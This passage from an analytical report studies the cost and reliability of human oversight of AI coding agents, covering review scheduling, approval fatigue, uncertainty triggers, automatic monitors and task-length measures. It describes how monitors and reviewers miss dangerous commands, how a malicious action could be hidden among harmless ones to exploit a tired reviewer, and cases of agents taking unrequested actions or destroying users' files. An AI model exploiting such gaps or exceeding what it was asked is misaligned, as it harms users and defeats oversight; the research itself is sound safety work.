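| Shopping | 273 s | 225 s | 17% |
| Image editing | 233 s | 216 s | 7% |
| Overcooked | 314 s | 265 s | 16% |
| All tasks | 265 s | 229 s | 14% |

Checks along the way cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred checks along the way, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference.

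Most of the saving was in the agent's time. Over the whole study, the agent's work took 78% of the time, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. With checks along the way, the time spent redoing work fell by 22% and diagnosis time fell by 17%. The total time spent on confirmations rose, although each one was 38% shorter because participants only had to consider the latest steps.

The 14% probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. An agent that gets each step right 93% of the time, the rate Zhou and colleagues assumed for Overcooked, would complete 31% of 16-step runs without a mistake. Extra checks would only slow those runs down. Participants also stayed at the screen throughout. A developer who needs five minutes to get back into the task would lose far more time on one extra check than the 36 seconds saved in the comparison.

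The study compared the rule only with a single final check, not with evenly spaced reviews. Its results therefore support having some reviews during the task, but they don't show that the rule places them better than equal spacing would.

### Why later gaps should be longer

If each review covers all the work so far, a late review costs more than an early one even when every step is equally risky. Luo and Ding analyse this case in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (July 2026). The agent produces a deliverable in *T* stages, and the person can review it at *K* of them, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*K*</sub>. The aim is to minimise

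*J* = Σ E(*w*<sub>*t*</sub> − *Z*<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + Σ *c*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>)

In the first sum, *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is the final version of the agent's work for stage *t*, and *Z*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the person wanted from that stage. The second sum is the cost of the reviews.

Luo and Ding assume that the expected mismatch depends only on the number of stages since the last review and grows with that number. A review reduces the mismatch in the stages it covers to a fixed fraction of what it was. They also assume that *c*(*s*) rises with *s*, as it does when the person rereads everything. Under these assumptions, the best gaps between reviews never shrink as the task goes on.

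Any schedule with a longer gap before a shorter one can be improved by swapping the two gaps. Suppose the developer reviews after five stages and again after two more. If she instead reviews after two stages and again after five more, the total mismatch is the same because the gap lengths haven't changed. But the first review now comes at stage 2 instead of stage 5, when there is less to read.

The result doesn't cover the stretch after the last review. Luo and Ding suggest putting that review at the end so nothing goes unchecked. The best gaps between reviews differ by at most one stage if reviews cost almost nothing, but if the cost rises fast enough, all the reviews belong in the first few stages.

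On the 400-step payment job, a developer who rereads everything at evenly spaced gates (steps 100, 200, 300 and 400) reads 1,000 steps in 250 minutes. With gates at steps 40, 120, 240 and 400, she reads 800 steps in 200 minutes. But the widening gaps give the agent more time to drift late in the job. If the expected mismatch grows in proportion to the steps since the last review, its total over the job is about 20% higher than with even spacing.

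Widening gaps also slow the growth of reading time. If each gap is 40 steps longer than the one before, with a last gate at the end, the 800-step job has six gates and takes 550 minutes to read, and the growth exponent is 1.46. With a gate every 100 steps, the reading takes 900 minutes and the exponent is 1.85. A developer who reads only new work has no such reason to widen the gaps, because her reviews don't get longer as the job goes on.

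### Two experiments with models as reviewers

Luo and Ding tested five schedules, each with three reviews in ten stages. In one experiment, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, one paragraph per stage. In the other, it built 10 web pages, one section per stage. Language models played every part, including the human reviewer, which had information on what the finished work should contain. The same model, in separate calls, served as the reviewer and as the judge that scored the results out of 10.

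| Reviews after stages | Related work: score | Related work: cost | Web pages: score | Web pages: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 | 24 |

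The ranges are one standard error either way. For related work, the cost is the average number of tokens the reviewer had to read. For web pages, it is the sum of the stage numbers, so reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 have a cost of 10.

Three reviews clearly gave better results than no reviews. The timing of the reviews made little difference to the related-work sections, where all five scores lie within 0.2 points of each other and their error bars overlap. Scores for the web pages varied more. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored more than a point higher than pages reviewed after stages 7, 8 and 9, but only 0.18 points higher than pages reviewed on the nearly even schedule, a difference within the error bars.

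The experiments are a weak test of the principle because only one of the five schedules breaks it. The gaps in the other four never shrink, including the nearly even one, whose gaps are two, three and three stages. The schedule that breaks the principle, with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9, also leaves the first seven stages without guidance, so its low score for web pages may have little to do with the order of the gaps. Its high cost follows from how Luo and Ding measured cost. Neither measure includes the time a human reviewer would need to get back into the work.

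### Early errors are common but hard to see

The case for early reviews is stronger if agents tend to go wrong early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on command-line tasks. The median failed run had 27 steps, but the error that decided the outcome typically came at step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble typically came later, around step 16.

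In one run, the agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. It found out at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. A reviewer who looked at the folder at step 7 could have spared the agent most of that work.

The study used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may fail at different points. Human review may also allow more time to fix an error. Agents typically had one step between the decisive error and the point of no return, but a reviewer can send the agent back to an earlier saved state.

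An early error may still be hard to recognise at an early gate. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes an automatic tool that searches failed runs for the step that caused the failure. The tool found the right step in 19% to 26% of cases when the error came in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54% to 57% when it came around the middle. Early errors often lie in a plan that hasn't yet produced any wrong code, and little correct work comes before them for comparison. Human reviewers may do better than the tool, but they have just as little evidence.

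An early review should probably focus on the agent's assumptions. At step 40 of the payment job there is little code to inspect, but the developer can ask whether stored prices include tax. In *Failure as a Process*, false premises caused 31% of the decisive errors, more than any other cause.

### Reviewing only risky actions

Another approach is to stop the agent only when an action meets some condition, wherever that action falls in the task. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences. The paper recommends choosing intervention points by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

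*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a simple version with three sets of rules. The system blocks some dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones without asking, and leaves the rest to a person. The designers sort actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

If only the steps that a rule flags need approval, a task can grow longer without needing more approvals. In *PegasusAI Studio*, for example, agents can read logs without approval, so a diagnosis that takes 100 steps needs no more approvals than one that takes ten.

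Suppose the payment job includes six irreversible actions that need approval, such as a live test charge or the switch to the new provider. As with milestones, a second shop might double that number, while badly organised code would add steps but no irreversible actions. The number of approval gates can therefore grow with task length with an exponent anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer's hours grow as slowly as the number of gates only if she doesn't also read the steps in between.

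People may also want the agent to stop when the task turns out to be ambiguous. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand long projects to AI, proposes that the user and the agent agree in advance which milestones and ambiguities call for a check-in. While waiting for an answer, the agent could gather information to help the user decide.

### Uncertainty as a trigger

A fixed list of risky actions won't catch a wrong data format, because editing a file is easy to undo. A trigger based on the agent's uncertainty might. *ReDAct* (2026) describes an agent that calculates its uncertainty about each proposed action from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. If the uncertainty is above a set threshold, a stronger model chooses the action. The agent could ask a person to choose instead.

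Uncertainty is better at identifying runs that will fail than at showing where to step in. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of automatic correction on 1,864 runs by two agents. They tried each kind at every step except the last, letting the agent finish the task each time. On one benchmark, a combination of 14 uncertainty measures ranked a failed run as more uncertain than a successful one up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But within a failed run, a step's uncertainty was almost unrelated to how much a correction there helped. The best single measure had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit from one of the four kinds of correction.

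Correcting a random step in runs that would have succeeded anyway also lowered the average score, by up to 14 points out of 100 for one agent and 32 for the other. Models made these corrections. A person might do less damage but can also reject correct work.

An agent could instead decide when to ask. It would need to ask often enough to avoid carrying on with wrong assumptions, without wasting the person's time by asking about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures both the share of an agent's questions that are relevant and the share of real obstacles that it asks about. None of the models tested did consistently well on both.

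False alarms make the number of gates grow with the length of the task. If the payment job has six actions that need approval and the trigger also fires by mistake on 2% of the 400 steps, there are 14 gates. At 800 steps, with the same six actions, there are 22. The growth exponent is 0.65 between these two lengths and approaches 1 on longer jobs, as false alarms increasingly outnumber real ones. Too many prompts may also lead people to approve without looking.

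### Routing by confidence in READY

The human review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% compared earlier come from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). READY is a method for finding the cheapest combination of an agent and human review that reaches a required level of reliability. The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand without review.

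Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Their target was 76% reliability, but they aimed for 81% to leave a margin. No clinician reviewed the answers, so they assumed that 90% of the cases sent for review would end up right.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance of giving a right answer more confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
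| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed more review because its stated confidence was a less reliable sign of its mistakes. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A team therefore can't use an agent's accuracy alone to predict how much review it will need.

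The exact percentages depend partly on which thresholds were available. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus had no threshold close to the target, so it overshot and needed 61.9% of cases reviewed. MiniMax M3 needed only 33.9%, although the two models were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide.

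The amount of human review also rises steeply with the required reliability. Once the target reached 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. No policy could meet a target above 90%, the reliability assumed for the reviewers.

READY sends whole finished cases for review, so the experiment doesn't show how the share sent to people would change if each case took more steps.

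### What a missed trigger costs

In READY, a missed trigger is a wrong answer that the agent gave with enough confidence that no one would review it. The published figures imply that about 11 in 100 cases were missed triggers for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 13 in 100 for GPT-5.4.

In a longer task, a missed mistake also affects the work that follows. Suppose the agent picks the wrong data format at step 72 of the payment job, and no trigger fires because the edit is reversible and the agent is confident. If the next gate is the final review, the agent may build another 328 steps on the mistake. At three minutes and 26 cents per step, that would waste more than 16 hours of run time and about $85, plus the developer's time to trace the fault. An ordinary gate at step 100 would limit the loss to 28 steps, or 84 minutes and about $7, if she notices the mistake then. Scheduled reviews are therefore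 useful even for a team that relies mainly on triggers.

Missing an irreversible action can cost far more than reviewing it. If a faulty refund run would overpay customers by $4,000 and a five-minute approval costs $4.17, the approval is worth its cost when it has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the mistake. The agent's average reliability is a poor reason to skip that approval, and Zhou and colleagues recommend mandatory checks on high-stakes actions however accurate people believe the system is.

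Automatic monitors still miss most failures while they are happening. In *Failure as a Process*, a separate model read the first part of a run and judged whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it found only 18% of the lost runs when it was given just the name of the task, and 29% when it was also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the point of no return. A team that uses such a monitor should at least give it the requirements, since they raised its detection of ignored requirements from 3% to 22%.

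Automatic checks rarely cost too much to be worth using, and the larger risk is that they clear work they should have stopped. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap screening model passes most work and sends the rest to a more expensive model for review. Screening saves money if it costs less than the reviews it avoids. If screening an item costs 10 cents and a developer's review costs $4.17, the screen has to clear only about 2.4% of items to cover its cost.

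The developer can't tell how often this happens from the flagged actions alone, so they also have to spot-check some actions that no trigger flagged. As with spot checks of a summary, these checks don't have to take longer on a longer task.

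## What reviewers do as approvals accumulate

The calculations so far assume that the developer checks the fortieth request as carefully as the first. Suppose she spends eight seconds on each of the first 30 command prompts in the payment job, then approves the rest in one second each without reading them. The 120 prompts of the 400-step job take her 5.5 minutes instead of 16, and the 240 prompts of an 800-step job take 7.5 minutes instead of 32. Her approval time has a growth exponent of only 0.45 because she has stopped checking, and she misses any errors in the prompts she doesn't read. Someone who only timed her might wrongly conclude that long tasks need less review time per step.

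### Nearly every request gets a yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans they see, which shows that they push back on larger proposals.

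Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules allow any command, and many more cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do.

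In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit the change. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

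About 77% of them still looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This extra scrutiny limits the harm from skimming only if dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence of what a user wants. Some proposed permission tools predict a user's decisions from past ones. If the developer approved 50 similar commands because she was tired, such a tool could make approving them a standing rule.

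Checking less can also be a reasonable decision. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted their effort to the stakes and the time available, and saw less value in checking after the agent had repeatedly succeeded. At $50 an hour, an eight-second check costs about 11 cents. If a mistake costs $4,000, even a check that catches every mistake is worth the money only if more than about one in 36,000 commands would cause one.

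### How many dangerous commands people catch

To test whether reviewers are still checking, a study has to include requests they should refuse. For its August 2026 post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

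Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers on their own machines. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may also have worked differently from the others. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. In its earlier post, the company reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

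If developers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, an approval prompt is worth much less than the calculation above suggests. About one in 4,900 commands would have to be dangerous for an eight-second check to be worth the time.

A team can run a similar test on its own reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. On the payment job, the harness could occasionally show the reviewer a fake request to send the provider's secret key to an unknown address, and not execute it even if she approves.

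### Approving less, interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

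Anthropic favours the explanation that automatic approval rises because people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent, though the rise could also mean that they care less as they get used to it. People who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also interprets the figures as a change in the form of oversight.

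Newer data give this explanation some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, which fits the finding that they are more willing to reject plans than commands.

But more interruptions per turn don't necessarily mean closer monitoring. In the February study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Turns also vary in length. In the newer data, each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. "Expert" there means someone who knows the subject of the task, not necessarily a longtime Claude Code user. But if experienced users' turns are longer to a similar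 degree, they would interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions, compared with once for new users.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. Usage data can't show how common each behaviour is, because they record interruptions but not the mistakes people overlooked.

The share of tool calls with human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's public API, through which other companies run their own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones such as writing a compiler. If a complex task had ten times as many tool calls as a simple one, the number with human involvement would rise 7.7-fold, a growth exponent of 0.89. This estimate is rough because complexity is different from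 length and "involvement" covers much more than approval. A model also classified both complexity and involvement, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

The agent's own questions replace some of the prompts that users switch off. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asking for approval or confirmation 11% of the time. Like other triggers based on uncertainty, these questions miss the agent's confident mistakes.

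### Fewer prompts without less checking

If too many prompts wear people down, an obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three ways of handling permissions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

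One group decided whether to allow each action. In another, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
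|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Screening removed 44% of the prompts but reduced review time by only about 16%. The average time per prompt rose from eight seconds to 12, probably because the remaining prompts included all the questionable actions. Halving the number of prompts is therefore unlikely to halve review time.

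The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants put off most decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the other 15. It is unclear why this group approved more than the others. Some of the most cautious participants may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, but that can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall.

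The difference in time between using rules and approving every action could be due to chance, and recruiters added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment. With only 18 actions, the experiment can't show what happens after hundreds of prompts. It does show that people let many unrequested actions through even after only a few prompts.

### Damage after automatic or uninformed approval

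*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. In 158 of them, users suffered confirmed harm, such as overwritten code, deleted documents or leaked passwords. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user got a prompt that didn't contain enough information for a sound decision. (Some reports involved both problems.) For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The prompt doesn't show that code, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help. People do better with more information, as Hossain and colleagues found when they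 showed reviewers the combined effect of an agent's actions.

These counts can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without prompts and did no damage, and people are more likely to report dramatic losses. Still, among the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved losses the user couldn't fully recover.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that replaces most prompts with a review at the end. It keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions, but the user still has to inspect the accumulated changes.

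### Systems that stop every few steps

Many developers let agents do less on their own. The earlier finding that 68% of deployed systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between July and October 2025, they surveyed people who build agents and received usable responses about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Only 60 of the responses covered the number of steps, and in 47% of those the agent ran fewer than five steps.

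These limits are mostly deliberate. In separate interviews, teams said the limits exist because the problems are hard, the agent's planning is unpredictable and responses need to be quick. Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, so the agent decided only how to do each one.

A developer who handled all 40 such stops on the 400-step payment job would have many chances to get used to approving. Pan and colleagues counted steps and did not measure how carefully people reviewed the work, so a short interval doesn't guarantee close oversight. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' networks, and agents have become much more capable since 2025, so the share may be lower now.

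Some of the teams interviewed were more selective about what they sent to reviewers. A model scored its confidence in each output, and experts reviewed the low-scoring ones plus a random sample of the rest.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each request beyond a certain number. The chance that she catches a dangerous action at her ℓ-th request is

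*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*<sub>min</sub>, 1 − *s* × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can handle before her reliability starts to fall. Each request after that lowers her reliability by *s* until it reaches the minimum, *r*<sub>min</sub>. Turan sets *s* at 0.02 and *r*<sub>min</sub> at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

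Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions that he had labelled by hand. A program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. Sending fewer actions means that the program lets some dangerous ones through by itself, while sending more tires the reviewer. This is the result for a capacity of 25:

| Policy | Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Share of dangerous actions that got through |
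|---|---|---|
| Safest threshold | 64% | 42% |
| Send everything | 100% | 57% |

A system that asks for approval of every action can be less safe than one that asks about only some. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

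No human reviewer took part. Turan chose the fatigue curve, and he acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. He labeled two-thirds of the actions dangerous, a far larger share than a developer would normally see. In the model, reviewers don't recover after a break, and a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session.

### Growth when missed errors count

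The table applies Turan's fatigue curve to the command prompts in the payment job, with a capacity of 25 and no recovery. Each prompt takes the developer eight seconds, at $50 an hour. One command in 1,000 is dangerous, and each one that the developer approves costs $4,000. These values are illustrative.

| Steps | Prompts | Developer's time | Dangerous commands missed | Time plus expected damage |
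|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 4 min | 1% | $5 |
| 200 | 60 | 8 min | 21% | $57 |
| 400 | 120 | 16 min | 50% | $255 |
| 800 | 240 | 32 min | 65% | $652 |

The reviewer's time grows linearly, but the total grows faster. Its growth exponent is 2.2 between 200 and 400 steps and 1.4 between 400 and 800. The exponent then approaches 1 because each further command adds the same expected damage once her reliability has reached its minimum.

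Breaks could make the cost grow linearly again. If the developer answers the 120 prompts in four sittings of 30 and recovers fully in between, she misses 1% of the dangerous commands instead of 50%. Returning to the task three extra times, at 5 minutes each, costs $12.50 and prevents about $237 of expected damage. The 800-step job needs eight sittings and costs twice as much.

The cost also grows almost linearly if she is inattentive from the start. If she catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, she misses 90% of them on the 400-step job and 92.5% on the 800-step job. The total costs are $445 and $915, which gives an exponent of 1.04. Fatigue therefore changes the exponent mainly for a reviewer who starts out careful, because one who already misses most dangerous commands can't get much worse.

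Without prompts, approval would take no time on either job, and the expected damage would be $480 for the shorter job and $960 for the longer one. The inattentive developer's 16 minutes of clicking reduce the total for the shorter job by only $35. A classifier that blocked 89% of dangerous commands, regardless of how many commands came before, would cut the expected damage to $53 and $106.

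## Steps, human-equivalent hours or clock time as the measure of task length

So far the payment job has been 400 steps long, or 800 in its longer version. At three minutes per step, 400 steps take 20 hours of run time, the clock time during which the agent works. The job also has a length in human-equivalent hours, the time a skilled person would need to do it without the agent. Suppose the 400-step version would take that person 40 hours, or one hour for every ten steps.

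If the ratios between steps, human-equivalent hours and clock time were the same for every job, the choice of unit wouldn't affect the growth exponent. But these ratios can change as jobs get longer, so approval cost can grow linearly in one unit but not in another.

### One cost, three growth exponents

Suppose the number of steps grows as human-equivalent hours to the power 0.8. This could happen if longer jobs contain more routine code, which takes a person hours to type but an agent writes in one step. A job that would take a person 80 hours then takes the agent 696 steps instead of 800. Suppose also that run time grows as steps to the power 1.1, because the model slows down as its context gets longer. With a gate every 20 steps, approval takes half a minute per step, as before.

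| | Shorter job | Longer job | Growth exponent of approval time in this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent hours | 40 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Agent steps | 400 | 696 | 1.00 |
| Run time | 20 h | 36.8 h | 0.91 |
| Approval time | 200 min | 348 min | |

If approval time grows as steps to the power *b*, and steps grow as human-equivalent hours to the power *p*, then approval time grows as human-equivalent hours to the power *b* × *p*. With *p* at 0.8, the exponent of 1.90 for a developer who re-reads everything would become 1.52. If a larger share of an agent's steps are unnecessary on long tasks, *p* might be 1.25, and the exponent of 0.87 for four gates would become 1.09. Approval time would then grow more slowly than steps but faster than human-equivalent hours.

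The choice of unit may partly explain why agents in OpenAI's data completed more of the longest tasks without intervention than expected from a constant risk per human-equivalent hour. A constant risk per step would fit October's shares, 46% and 35%, if doubling the human time multiplied the steps by only 1.35, which makes *p* about 0.44. The March figures give almost the same value, 0.47. Steps probably don't grow that slowly, so the unit is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

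### What counts as a step

Steps are the unit closest to the approval process, because a harness normally stops an agent between steps and the spacing law uses errors per step. Researchers can also count steps exactly from a log, without estimating how long a person would have taken.

The number of steps in a task depends on whether a step is a turn or a tool call. Akewar and Ranjan's runs averaged 3.25 steps when counted by turn, but would have had about 29 when counted by tool call. A rule that requires human approval after every ten steps would never stop the average run if steps were turns, but would stop it twice if they were tool calls. The error rate per step also depends on the definition. An agent with a 0.5% chance of error at each tool call has a 4.4% chance of at least one error in a turn of nine calls.

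No fixed factor converts tool calls into turns. In these runs, most tool calls came in the first turn, and each later turn had about two. If long tasks have more tool calls per turn than short ones, a cost that grows linearly with tool calls grows faster than linearly with turns.

The main agent may start extra agents, called subagents, to share the work. If four subagents take 100 steps each at the same time, the developer has 400 steps to inspect, but the run takes only as long as 100 steps.

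Steps also measure the agent's run rather than the task. Suppose one agent finishes the payment job in 400 steps and another takes 800 because it keeps editing the wrong files. If approval costs the same per step for both, the team pays twice as much to approve the same result from the second agent, but a chart of cost against steps would show nothing wrong with it. A manager who has to budget for approval before the run also doesn't know how many steps it will take.

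### Human-equivalent hours and the value of the task

Human-equivalent hours describe the task itself, so a team can use them to compare agents and to check whether delegation is worthwhile. The payment job would take a developer 40 hours by hand. With an approval gate every 20 steps, she spends 200 minutes on approvals, or about 8% of those 40 hours.

If the reviewer re-reads everything at each gate, still assuming ten steps per human-equivalent hour, approval takes 48% of the time needed to do the job by hand at 400 steps and 90% at 800 steps. At 900 steps, approval takes 90 hours, as long as doing the job by hand. We can't find this limit from the growth exponent, because the limit depends on how much time the agent saves.

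METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in a post on metrics of agent capability that comparing people and agents requires a common unit such as dollars. The agent's work on the 400-step job costs $104 at 26 cents per step, and approval adds $167 at $50 an hour. Doing the job by hand would cost $2,000. Measuring in dollars, however, leaves out most of the delay.

### METR's time horizon

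The best-known measure in human-equivalent hours is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human time, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and normally uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates success to length, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

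log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher *α* means a more capable agent, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, so *t* = 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>.

By this method, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's January 2026 post on the limits of the method gives Claude Opus 4.5 about 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

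| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The intervals are wide because only five of the task suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above that length are unreliable.

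In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The payment job, at 40 hours, is about as long as the tasks reported for GPT-6 Astra.

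A horizon doesn't show how much supervision a task of that length needs. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the payment job is like the tasks it always failed, rejecting the work and asking for another attempt won't help, although the spacing law assumes every new attempt has the same chance of success.

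METR also doesn't add up the time for separate pieces of work. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them. This distinction matters for approval because a reviewer can judge each of 40 unrelated fixes alone, but not each part of a 40-hour migration.

### Errors in the human times

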